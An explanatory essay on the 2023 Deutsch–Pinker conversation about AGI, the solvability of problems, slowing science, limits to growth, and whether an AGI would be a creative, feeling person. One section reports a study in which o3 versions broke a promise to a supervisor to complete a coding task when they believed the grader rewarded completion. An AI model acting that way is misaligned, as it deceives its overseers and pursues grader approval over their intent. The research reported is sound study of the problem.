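# David Deutsch and Steven Pinker's 2023 conversation on AGI and progress

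## The conversation and the case for progress that the two men share

On 19 December 2023 the Australian podcaster Joe Walker released a conversation about artificial intelligence and progress between the physicist David Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker. It was episode 153 of his podcast and ran for just under two hours. Both men had been his guests before and had written well-known defences of the Enlightenment, but they had never debated each other in public, so the episode was titled *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT about a year earlier, and people in the field were arguing over whether such systems would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full mental range of a human being, and whether such a machine might wipe out humanity.

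The two men spend about the first hour on AI. They discuss whether AGI makes sense as an idea, whether an AGI would have rights and feelings, how much work should go into AI safety, and whether it is reasonable to put a number on the chance of an AI catastrophe. They then turn to how children learn language and how far genes explain differences between people. After that, Walker plays the pessimist about progress, asking whether to halt some technologies, why science seems to have slowed, and whether growth must end.

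Walker is silent for long stretches, which he had not planned. In *2023 Retrospective*, an interview one of his listeners conducted soon afterwards, he explained that his software kept freezing in the first part, so he could not follow the argument or interrupt it. He thought the episode "under-moderated" and was disappointed with it. Some standard objections therefore never came up, such as the point that machines with quite different aims might all gather resources and keep themselves running as a means to those aims.

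### Where each man argues from

Introducing the two men, Walker credits Pinker with the strongest empirical defence of the Enlightenment and Deutsch with the best defence from first principles. Deutsch, who works at Oxford, helped found the theory of quantum computers. He reasons from what physics and the theory of computation allow, and from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of knowledge. Popper held that people guess at explanations, criticise the guesses and keep what survives, rather than reading theories off from observation. Deutsch thinks the great discovery of the Enlightenment was how to make a stable society out of this process of guessing and criticism, through what Popper called "traditions of criticism".

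Pinker, a Harvard professor, reasons from cognitive science and, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), from long-term data on lifespan, poverty, violence and other measures of welfare. Such data can show that life has improved, which an argument from physics could not, but they can't show that it will keep improving. An argument from physics might show that nothing prevents further improvement, so the two cases for progress fit together rather well. The men also agree on how to explain what people do. Pinker told Deutsch that he had taken to Deutsch's work at once because both of them look for explanations in knowledge and thought rather than in the wiring of the brain.

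### Computers, explainers and AGI

A universal computer is a machine that people can program to carry out any computation that any other computer can. Deutsch remarked that the computer he was speaking on was universal for all practical purposes, because it differs from the theoretical ideal only in having finite memory and eventually breaking down. Universality determines which programs a machine could run, but it doesn't supply the knowledge in them. A new universal computer needs a program to speak French, for example, and somebody has to create the knowledge that goes into that program.

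Deutsch applies the same idea to minds with his term "universal explainer," which means a being that can, in principle, come to understand anything that can be understood. He holds that people are universal explainers and that this ability makes them people.

Deutsch distinguishes sharply between AI and AGI. He sees an AI as a tool that performs tasks people set, such as ChatGPT or the software of a driverless car. An AGI would be a program that creates new explanations as a person does. Deutsch regards it as a different kind of technology, one that no amount of improvement to AI tools would produce. Pinker uses the term more loosely, for a machine that does everything a human does or does it far better, and he doubts that the idea is coherent. Some, but by no means all, of their disagreement comes from this difference in usage.

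### The principle that problems are solvable

When Walker asked each man what he valued in the other's work, Pinker cited Deutsch's principle that any problem can be solved with the right knowledge, unless a solution would break the laws of nature. Pinker had used this principle as the epigraph to *Enlightenment Now*. He also cited Deutsch's motto that problems are inevitable, problems are solvable, and solutions create new problems.

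The reasoning is in Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that for any physical change people might want to make with a given amount of time and resources, either a law of nature rules it out or the only obstacle is that they don't know how to make it. There is no third case, he says, in which physics permits a change but nobody could ever achieve it, whatever they knew. Such a permanent failure would itself be a regularity in nature and would need an explanation. That explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so physics would rule the change out after all.

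The principle excludes a world in which human improvement has a limit other than the laws of physics. A sceptic could still complain that it is close to empty, since after any failure one can say that the right knowledge was missing. The principle also depends on a further assumption, because the right knowledge might exist in principle and still be beyond human minds, as calculus is beyond a dog. Deutsch supplies that assumption with his claim that people are universal explainers. It is not clear that Pinker goes so far. Later in the conversation he says he thinks one question, whether a machine that behaves like a person really feels anything, "is not solvable". That is hard to reconcile with his epigraph, at least if the epigraph covers questions as well as practical problems.

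None of this guarantees progress. The argument depends mostly on the condition "given the right knowledge", and nobody can promise that people will create that knowledge, or create it in time. Limits on time and resources matter too. It may be possible to deflect an asteroid with fifty years' warning but impossible with a week's. Deutsch's optimism leaves plenty of room for failure. In *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible*, Deutsch (2007) argued that when people fail to improve their lot, it is because they have not found the solution, and not because trying carries an inherent penalty. He told Pinker that for most of history societies had kept themselves stable in ways that destroyed creativity. He also said that civilisation must eventually find a way to spread the Enlightenment to hostile states, "otherwise we're doomed". Pinker rejects optimism as a sunny temperament, but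 thinks it reasonable to expect progress because of the historical record and arguments like Deutsch's.

### Why science seems to have slowed

Walker suggested to Deutsch and Pinker that science and technology have advanced more slowly since about 1970. One kind of explanation is that researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, so new ideas are harder to find. Another is that the culture has changed, with academia becoming too bureaucratic or society too averse to risk. Walker thought the slowdown was too large for culture to explain most of it.

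Pinker suspected that any slowdown in scientific discovery came partly from harder problems and partly from worsening institutions. Unless all scientific problems are equally hard, people will tend to solve the easy ones first, and the rest will take longer. He was not sure that anyone could measure the rate of discovery, and he could think of many breakthroughs since the 1970s. He also saw institutions getting worse, above all in what he called a retreat from meritocracy, with American schools weakening their programmes for gifted children and their specialised science and mathematics teaching.

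Deutsch denied that there is less low-hanging fruit now than a century ago. He said that a fundamental discovery also creates "new fruit trees". His example was his own field, the theory of quantum computers. Nobody could have found it in 1850, because the problem did not exist until there were both quantum theory and computers. Physicists and mathematicians had the ingredients by the 1930s, 40s and 50s, but nobody thought of computation as a matter of physics until the 1980s. Deutsch blames the culture of research for the delay. Physicists had come to treat theories as instruments for prediction rather than as accounts of reality, and the mathematicians who dominated computer science thought computation was abstract and could be studied without physics. He believes that the systems of funding, careers and education have since come to suppress fundamental work in favour of small steps.

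"I'd like to echo David," Pinker then said, and he gave the example that before Darwin, nobody could have asked what adaptive function music has. He conceded that new understanding opens new questions, and said he should have thought of it. He did not take back his claim that people solve easy problems before hard ones, and the two claims are compatible. New easy problems can appear while people solve the old ones, and whether the supply rises or falls depends on which happens faster.

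The best-known measurements show that growth takes more research than it used to, which seems to favour Pinker's half of the story but could have several causes. As Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* recounts, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists showed in 2020 that the density of computer chips had kept growing by about 35% a year, but that by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace as in 1971. The pattern for crop yields was similar. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counted ideas more directly, using 45 years of patents from American firms, and found that firms now get more patents from a given amount of research than they used to. Growth beyond what the patents account for has weakened. The Asterisk essay attributes this to markets in which inventive firms no longer take business from sluggish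 ones, an explanation that neither Pinker nor Deutsch considered.

Patents are a poor guide to Deutsch's complaint, though, because he was talking about fundamental discoveries. A closer measure is "disruptiveness", which is high when later authors cite a paper without also citing the work that came before it, as if the paper had made that work obsolete. *Below the Surface* (2026) estimates that the average disruptiveness of scientific papers fell by about 90% between 1945 and 2010. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gathered 105 studies of this trend, the large majority of which report a decline. Some of these researchers also wrote the 2023 paper that made the decline famous, so they have a stake in the result. Their inventory does include a dissenting study, in which the trend from 1995 to 2015 is indistinguishable from noise after statistical controls.

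The exceptions they list include AI research after 2014 and fetal surgery, where disruptiveness rose. They note that exceptions often lie in young or fast-changing fields, which is roughly what one would expect from Deutsch's fruit trees. But if fields start out fertile and then settle down, Pinker is also right that the easy problems in each go first. The remaining question is why new fields do not open often enough to keep up the average. Wu and colleagues find many possible causes, including bigger teams and peer reviewers who turn away unorthodox work, but no clear main cause. Recent changes to gifted programmes cannot have caused the steepest part of the fall, which came between 1945 and 1990. Deutsch's charge against the research system as a whole fits the timing better, but his evidence for it in the conversation was mostly the history of one field.

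### Whether growth must end

Walker's last question was whether the physical limits to growth should make anyone a pessimist. If the economy keeps growing at about 2% a year, then within some 10,000 years people would have to produce an implausible amount from every atom they can reach. Walker took the argument from the philosopher William MacAskill and from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the long-run future. In the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill credits it to Karnofsky, who built on the work of the economist Robin Hanson.

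If the economy grows 2% a year for 10,000 years, it will be 1.02^10,000, or about 10^86, times its present size. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, estimates that there are fewer than 10^70 atoms in the galaxy, and nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support at least 10^16 economies the size of today's.

Deutsch granted part of this. A civilisation spreading at the speed of light fills a sphere whose volume grows as the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. (The volume grows by a fraction of about 3/t in year t, so its growth drops below 2% a year after 150 years.) But he rejected the conclusion. He said atoms may not be the limit, because people might build computers out of quarks or something far smaller, at scales where nobody yet knows how nature behaves. He added that, as far as anyone knows, there is no minimum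 to the energy a given computation needs. And since cosmologists revise their theories every decade or so, he argued that it is absurd to project today's cosmology 10,000 years ahead to reach a gloomy result.

Pinker replied that growth need not mean more stuff. People thrive on knowledge, he said, and an economy can grow through better cures, better entertainment and new discoveries, which rearrange information without using more energy or material. Deutsch added that much of this growth might consist of replacing old information with better information.

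Karnofsky had answered that reply two years earlier in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He asks the reader to imagine that the best second of a human life is worth as much as the whole world now produces in a year, and that one person for every atom in the galaxy lives a year made up entirely of such seconds. He calculates that after a little over 10,000 years of 2% growth, each of those years would have to be some 20 billion times better than that. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year; with the correct number, the required improvement is ten times larger.) He grants that this does not prove such growth impossible, but he sees no reason to expect it.

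Pinker's point therefore only delays the limit, unless value per atom can rise without end. Deutsch's appeal to unknown physics is fair, but future physicists may find tighter limits as well as looser ones. Neither man needs to win this argument, however, because the principle they share concerns what people can come to know and do, and does not specify how fast. Karnofsky concludes that growth at today's pace will stop, perhaps after a burst of much faster growth, but a civilisation whose economy no longer doubles every 35 years could still go on solving problems.

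Despite these shared views, Pinker and Deutsch disagree about AGI. Pinker doubts that general intelligence is a sound concept, while Deutsch thinks the theory of computation proves that an AGI is possible. Deutsch expects an AGI to be a person, with feelings and a claim to freedom, but Pinker sees no reason why a capable machine should want freedom or feel anything. They also disagree about whether it makes sense to put a number on one's belief that AI will end in disaster, though neither expects it to.

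## Is general intelligence a sound idea, and is it near?

### The argument from universal computation

Deutsch's case that an AGI is possible comes from the theory of computation. He told Walker that he thought it so obvious that he filled in the gaps only in case one of them seemed mysterious to somebody. In steps, it runs:

1. Real computers are, for practical purposes, universal computers.
2. A universal computer can perform any computation that any physical object can perform.
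3. A brain is a physical object, and thinking is a computation that it performs.
4. So some program would make a computer think as a person does, and that program would be an AGI.
5. No program can do more than a universal computer can, so nothing could have a wider range than an AGI.

Deutsch left out the step about brains at first, but he relied on it later, when he pointed to his head and said "there ain't nothing here but computation". The step about physical objects rests partly on his own theorem that a universal quantum computer can do whatever any other quantum computer can. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to name something a brain does that no computer could imitate. Pinker did not try to, at least for intelligent behaviour. He agreed that a universal machine could in theory converse in any language, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby, and doubted only that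 this had much to do with what engineers can build.

The doubt is fair, because the argument proves that a program exists without giving any way to find it. There are 2^8,000,000 possible programs a million bytes long, or about 10^2,400,000, and nobody could find one that thinks by trying them all. Deutsch accepts this, since somebody still has to create the knowledge that goes into the program. Nobody can work out from the theory of computation how long that will take, and people have guessed badly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used to think that working out how to use all that computing power might take centuries or millennia. In a comment that New Savanna reproduced in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), he admitted that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution".

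The last step has a different kind of gap, because it limits what a machine could compute given enough time and memory, but not how fast. Speed can matter a lot in Deutsch's own field, quantum computing. A quantum computer can compute only the functions that an ordinary computer can, but people want to build one because it would compute some of them far faster.

Deutsch answered the objection about speed in Dwarkesh Patel's 2022 interview *David Deutsch*. He said that every hardware limit on human thought comes down to speed or memory, and that people can add both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he argued, people can use that technology to think faster themselves. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily, but he didn't pursue the point. Deutsch's answer shows that people could catch up with a faster machine, but it doesn't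 show that they would do so soon. An AGI would already be running on the fast hardware, while people would still have to invent a way to connect their brains to it.

Deutsch's argument also assumes that people can understand any idea an AGI could. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks they may not be able to, and that just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics, there may be ideas that some other being could grasp but no human could. Deutsch replied that any special hardware for having such ideas would itself be a computer, so people could imitate it and attach the imitation to a brain. This reply addresses limits of hardware, and for any other limits he relies on his claim that people are universal explainers.

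Even if Deutsch is right, two minds with the same range can be very unequal opponents. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that there is no ceiling on AI at the human level, and they give the board game Go as an example. Within a year, programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. Deutsch could accept this, since a person with a pencil and unlimited time could carry out the same calculations as the program, but the person would still lose an actual match.

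### Whether "general" means anything

Pinker objects to the concept of general intelligence rather than the mathematics. He told Walker that intelligence is "a gadget", a mechanism that solves certain problems in certain environments and may be useless in others. He had made the argument more fully in a June 2022 essay, which Aaronson published on his blog with a reply. Pinker defined intelligence there as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He argued that the definition must include the goal because a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. The environment matters too, since a clever strategy under professional rules may be a poor one under college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He found most descriptions of AGI either circular ("smarter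 than humans in every way", with no account of "smarter") or mystical.

Deutsch uses AGI to mean a program that can create new explanations. Nobody knows how to write one, but it is clear enough what it would have to do, so the charge of incoherence applies better to looser talk of AGI than to Deutsch's description. He did correct Pinker's use of the word "algorithm". Strictly speaking, an algorithm must finish and must compute the function it was designed for, whereas a physicist who sets out to solve a problem may report a year later that it has no solution. Pinker accepted the correction.

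Pinker also argued that one machine for everything would be a bad product, because nobody wants a single device that can both fly people across the Atlantic and perform brain surgery. He thought it was the wrong approach to "keep hoping that ChatGPT will eventually drive", because driving calls for different knowledge, kinds of inference and timescales.

Deutsch answered with the example of his washing machine. Fifty years ago, its electronics would have been a custom circuit board that could only run a washing machine. Then microprocessors became so cheap that manufacturers found it easier to program a universal computer than to design a special circuit. He expects intelligence to make the same jump to universality. Pinker replied that nobody should try to play video games on a washing-machine chip, and Deutsch conceded that specialised hardware will always be useful for input and output,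 and probably for graphics. He still thought it might be convenient to make the underlying computation general.

The example is weaker than it looks, because although the chip could run any program, somebody wrote the one it does run specifically for washing. Manufacturers put specialised knowledge on general hardware, which is roughly what Pinker recommends. For AI, the question is whether it is cheaper to teach one system many jobs or to build a separate system for each. If separate systems were cheaper, as Pinker's side of the argument would have it, that would show that an AGI is inefficient, but not that the idea makes no sense.

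### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, his reply to the 2022 essay, Aaronson (2022) admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence. He instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If thinking is computation, such a machine is possible in principle, because it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Thousands of copies, along with a sped-up John von Neumann and Jane Austen, would soon be the main intellectual force on Earth. Aaronson thought most people would call that superintelligence, whatever the word means exactly, and that how to build it would then be a question for engineers rather than philosophers.

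Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker did not see why producing such advice in seconds would count as superintelligent. He also argued that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories to search, a machine a thousand times faster can search only about ten bits further in the same time.

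Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". He had assumed a machine as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories, and only then sped it up. He was right, because the search argument works against a machine that guesses blindly, and Einstein didn't. The example describes at least one thing that deserves the name and breaks no law of nature, which is what Aaronson needed it to do.

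Pinker also had a better argument, which came up again in his conversation with Deutsch. Particle accelerators and clinical trials don't produce data any faster when people think faster about the results. "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," he wrote. Aaronson had partly allowed for this by saying that his simulated Einstein would have to wait for human physicists to run his experiments, and that the wait would seem excruciatingly long to him.

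### Whether machines are getting smarter across the board

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who took part in the emails behind that exchange, returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026. He had challenged Pinker to a public debate, which Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander quoted and answered Pinker's arguments one by one in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker still held that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

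Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the machines will pass human beings. He reminded Pinker that the earliest models gave the wrong answer when asked how many trophies are on a table if there are two and somebody adds another. In 2022 Pinker had been asked, in effect, whether larger models would stop making such mistakes, and he wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it". GPT-4 could do the sum, and by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Pinker had hedged, and had added that better performance would not show that the models were approaching AGI, "whatever that is", but he plainly expected less progress than there was.

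Alexander also denies treating intelligence as a magic fluid. People who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats and across animal species. Alexander sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills. In 2022, Pinker had compared *g* to horsepower, which is a real quantity but doesn't explain how a car moves. This comparison seems to help Alexander more than Pinker, because Alexander isn't trying to explain how the machines work, and engineers do build cars with more horsepower.

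Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, sides with Pinker. He argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts, and he quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence as a measurable capacity is just "what the tests test". Brock may be right, but some comparisons don't require amounts. If one system does better than another at every task, it is more capable however the tasks are weighted, and GPT-6 does better than GPT-3 at nearly every task. Pinker can still fairly ask "Smarter at what?" when AI is compared with people, because each is still better at some tasks and the answer depends on how much weight one gives to each.

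Continued progress in AI also doesn't guarantee that it will surpass humans. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, and says only that nobody has a good argument for putting the limit just below the human level. That leaves Pinker to justify such a limit, but it doesn't quite prove the forecast. The record does undermine Pinker's 2023 advice to expect little from a single general system.

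### Experiments and runaway improvement

Pinker and Deutsch both doubted the idea of runaway improvement, in which an AI makes itself smarter at an ever faster rate. Pinker said that an AI can't deduce the state of the world from first principles, and can't learn whether a treatment works any faster than somebody can run the trial. Deutsch traced the idea to the belief that an AI could improve its own hardware. He said that better hardware requires science, which requires experiments, and that these take time however fast the machine thinks.

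We can estimate the strength of this argument with a little arithmetic. Suppose experiments that nobody can hurry take up a share *s* of research time, and AI makes everything else *k* times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*), which can't exceed 1/*s*. If those experiments take a fifth of the time, making everything else a thousand times faster makes research just under five times faster. That is nothing like an explosion, but it would still be a very big change.

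The share varies, however, and Deutsch spoke only of hardware. An AI can also improve through better software, such as a training method that gets more out of the same chips. Researchers can test a training method on a computer, without waiting for a factory or a patient. They can often try an idea on a small model first, and a more efficient method means the next experiments need less computing. Deutsch's argument as he stated it therefore doesn't cover software. Pinker's broader argument still partly applies, because training runs take time and chips are limited.

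Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that people who expect superintelligence soon think AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years, and that this loop will then make progress dramatically faster. By the arithmetic above, the length of training runs limits how fast the loop can go, unless better methods also shorten the runs.

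Williams points out that these people combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. Progress from one GPT generation to the next supports the first claim, but it doesn't show how much of that progress AI itself produced. Deutsch and Pinker's argument was always about speed, and it holds up best where knowledge has to come from the physical world.

### How near AGI is

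In 2023 Deutsch said he saw "no sign" of AGI on the horizon. He was sure it would come one day, but guessed that people would be talking only about AI "for a very long time yet".

AI has since improved enormously. As Alexander recalls, Pinker noted early in 2023 that models at the time couldn't work out that somebody alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon. Less than four years later, a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The argument about experiments doesn't apply to that result, because mathematicians need no laboratory and a computer can check each step of a proof.

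Even so, forecasters don't expect machines to be able to do everything soon. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) in April and May 2026. It asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens before 2100. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047. The panel might give earlier dates now, but beating professionals in all these occupations is a far broader test than solving a famous mathematics problem.

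Deutsch would not accept that milestone as a definition, because he doesn't judge intelligence by counting tasks. He discussed the question publicly with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 September 2025. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports him saying that people know one another to be general intelligences by their stories, and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". Altman then proposed a test in which a future GPT-8 works out quantum gravity, the theory that would unite quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity, and can also tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

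Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* objects that a machine might solve quantum gravity and still be poor at many other things. Deutsch defines AGI as the ability to create explanations, which he thinks is universal once a being has it, so the objection doesn't apply to his definition. The Navier–Stokes result falls short of his standard because mathematicians had already singled out the problem as one of the most important in their field, so solving it doesn't show that a model can choose its own problems.

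The harder part of Altman's test is judging whether GPT-8's story about why it chose a problem is true. A language model can write a plausible account either way, so somebody would have to check the story against a record of what GPT-8 had done.

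## Would an AGI be a person?

Deutsch wants to know how a machine came to choose its problem because he thinks anything that can make such choices is a person. He told Walker that AGIs "will be people, and they will have rights", and that making them do huge computations for us would be slavery. Pinker asked why a powerful computer would mind being a slave, and whether there would be anybody inside it to suffer. These two questions could have different answers, since a machine might defy its owners without feeling anything, or suffer and still obey them.

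### Whether a creative machine could be obedient

Pinker relies on a claim he traces to the philosopher David Hume, that how able a system is does not settle what it wants. Slave owners used to say that their slaves were content and had no wish for autonomy. That was false of human beings, Pinker said, but it could be true of a machine whose designers had given it different goals from ours. Deutsch answered that he wouldn't call such a machine general, and that "if we want it to be creative, then it can't be obedient". His argument runs:

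1. Nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will need. In 1900, nobody would have looked to the uranium atom for a way to produce all the electricity people would want in 2000.
2. So if designers bar a machine from some ideas, it will eventually reach a dead end. A machine built in 1900 that could not think of uranium would never have invented nuclear power.
3. A creative machine must also choose between lines of inquiry, such as steam engines and solar energy, and it needs values to do so.
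4. If its values are fixed, it will reach another dead end once it has tried everything they allow.
5. So it must be able to change its values, and nobody can count on such a machine to obey.

Pinker accepted that the machine would need "no constraints on knowledge", but he asked why it would need no constraints on goals. He used "goal" to mean a set state that a system works to reach, as a thermostat does. He argued that people could let a machine look anywhere for a new melody or a new cure, but it still would not want to get up and walk around unless somebody had programmed that drive into it. Deutsch replied that a thermostat is not creative, and that a creative system always has to deal with conflicting goals.

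The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Somebody who gives up on steam and turns to solar energy still wants electricity, so the example shows only that a machine must be free to change its intermediate aims. Deutsch could add that the physicists who discovered radioactivity were not trying to generate electricity, and that a machine focused on that goal might have ignored radioactivity. But that is a reason to make a machine curious about many things, and its owners could still decide what to do with its discoveries.

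Deutsch (2019) had made a better case in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He wrote that objectives are ideas like any others, which a thinker creates and improves while searching. Programmers have improved chess programs by confining them ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could learn to win at chess too, but it could also decide mid-game to play the most interesting move or invent a new game. In a 2025 interview on Sana's podcast *Strange Loop*, he gave the example of gardeners, who have no fixed idea of what a garden is and work it out while they garden.

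Many worthwhile jobs have goals that nobody could write down beforehand. Even so, a gardener can revise the plan every week and still be working for the client. Deutsch told Pinker that winning the Second World War took pure mathematics and crossword-solving. The codebreakers who supplied those skills were free to use any idea they liked, for a purpose their governments had set. They could have refused, but it isn't clear that their creativity depended on being able to refuse.

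The economist Tyler Cowen raised a related objection in *How to test for AGI?* (2021), a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He asked what would be wrong with enslaving AIs if we enslaved them no more than nature has enslaved us to drives for sex and status. People did not choose those drives but are still creative, so some fixed goals must be compatible with creativity. But the drives control people rather badly. Humans have a sex drive because it led their ancestors to have children, yet they use contraception.

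A more modest version of Deutsch's conclusion still holds, which is that nobody could guarantee that a creative machine would obey. He argued in the 2019 essay that without running an AGI, no one can prove from its initial state what it will never think. The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen, whom Reid Blackman interviewed for *Existentialist Risk*, likewise argue that an AGI would have the intellectual capacity to reject the values its makers gave it. Even so, it might never use that capacity, and it could consider an idea without acting on it.

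People who worry about AI risk also start from the premise that goals and intelligence are independent, which they call the orthogonality thesis. Pinker infers that a brilliant machine need not want freedom, while they infer that such a machine need not want anything good for human beings. Both inferences are valid, but Pinker's is reassuring only if engineers can give a machine the goals they intend. Nobody can set a language model's goals as directly as they can set a thermostat.

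### Which goals a model learns

Developers shape the behaviour of their leading models partly by reinforcement learning. A grader, usually a program, scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that pursues only high scores will act just like one that pursues its developers' goals, as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart.

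Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders at OpenAI who preferred honesty, while the other's reversed these preferences. Both copies then got a coding job that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A version from early in the run broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In tests of coding style, models also followed the grader more as training went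 on, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

The developers did not get the goal they intended, so Pinker's thermostat is a poor model of how such systems acquire goals, although he could fairly say that none of this resembles a craving for freedom. Safety training might reduce the problem, but Højmark and colleagues warn that it might instead teach a model what the grader rewards in particular settings.

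The experiment is awkward for Deutsch as well. A model that breaks its promise because it expects the grader to approve has defied its developers, but not because of values it worked out for itself. So a machine can be disobedient without being anything like a person. Deutsch also wrote in 2019 that a stream of rewards and punishments imposed from outside would be "poison" to an AGI, as it is to human creative thought. Developers have since greatly expanded this kind of training, and their models have solved famous problems in mathematics. He can reconcile his claim with these results only by saying that the models are not creative.

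### What Deutsch means by creativity

Pinker thought ChatGPT "pretty creative", citing a poem about electrons that Deutsch had put on his website. Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. He uses "creativity" to mean making new explanatory knowledge, and he denies that this is just a matter of mixing old ideas. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), he compares it with the evolution of the pterodactyl, whose ability to fly was not hidden in its flightless ancestors. Similarly, the design of the skyscraper was not already there when people were banging rocks together.

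Deutsch's exchange with Pinker about twins shows that he also means something more personal. Walker had asked whether the heritability of behaviour limits what people can understand. Pinker explained that heritability measures how much of the difference between people in a particular group is due to genetic differences, and does not explain any one person's actions. He added that identical twins raised together correlate at only about 0.5 on many traits, so genes and a shared home leave about half of the variation unexplained. Pinker suggested that the rest might come from chance events in brain development, or from trains of thought that start out almost alike and then diverge.

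Deutsch liked the second suggestion, but thought it more illuminating to say that one twin decided autonomy mattered more to him than praise, and the other didn't. The unexplained half doesn't measure creativity, since it includes luck and errors in the tests. But the example illustrates Deutsch's view that creative people work out what to want as well as how to get it.

It is then hard to see what evidence could count against him. The obvious candidate is the OpenAI model's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay inspired by Deutsch, argues that language models only remix their training data. That seems wrong about a solution mathematicians had looked for and not found, unless mathematicians only remix things too. Deutsch's point about the pterodactyl also applies to the solution, which did not exist anywhere until the model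 found it.

Deutsch could give a better reply. In the *Strange Loop* interview, he contrasted mental arithmetic, which has a well-defined objective, with most of life, which doesn't. A proof also has a well-defined objective, because a computer can check every step. He could therefore deny that the OpenAI model was creative without inventing an excuse after the event. But if he counts a machine as creative only when it chooses its own goals, obedient machines are uncreative by definition. That would leave open whether they could discover everything people want to know.

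To avoid this, Deutsch needs to name an achievement that would count as creative however it came about. Altman's quantum gravity test, which Deutsch accepted, comes close. But suppose a model worked out quantum gravity only because a physicist asked it to. It would have created a deep new explanation while following orders. Deutsch would then have to admit that creativity and obedience are compatible, or stop defining creativity as the making of explanations. He might resist the test, since he said in the same interview that the sign of AGI would be a published theory of how it works rather than anything a machine did.

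### Whether it would feel anything

Pinker also asked whether an AGI would have subjective experience, and so be someone who could suffer or flourish. Deutsch thought this "inevitable" because he takes general intelligence to include it. He said his argument from universal computation also covers the brain's hormones and other chemicals, since a computer can simulate their effects as accurately as anyone likes. If a machine ran the same computation as a brain and still felt nothing, human experience would have to involve something besides computation. Deutsch called that dualism, the view that mind is something in addition to the physical world.

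He supported this with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a silicon chip that does the same job, then repeat this until no neurons are left. Deutsch said you wouldn't notice. Pinker granted that nobody watching would notice, but asked how anyone could know what it was like for the patient. He said it might be like falling asleep, so that by the end "you're dead subjectively" while your body goes on talking and pursuing goals.

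Asking the patient would not help. Each chip sends the same signals as the neuron it replaced, so the patient will say "I feel fine" whether or not they still have experiences. The patient will presumably also believe it, at least if beliefs depend on those signals. Pinker's possibility therefore requires people to lose their experiences, gradually or all at once, without ever suspecting it. That is very strange, and its strangeness is the best argument for Deutsch's side. But it is not a contradiction, and Deutsch needs one to settle the matter "before we ever do any experiments", as he said he could.

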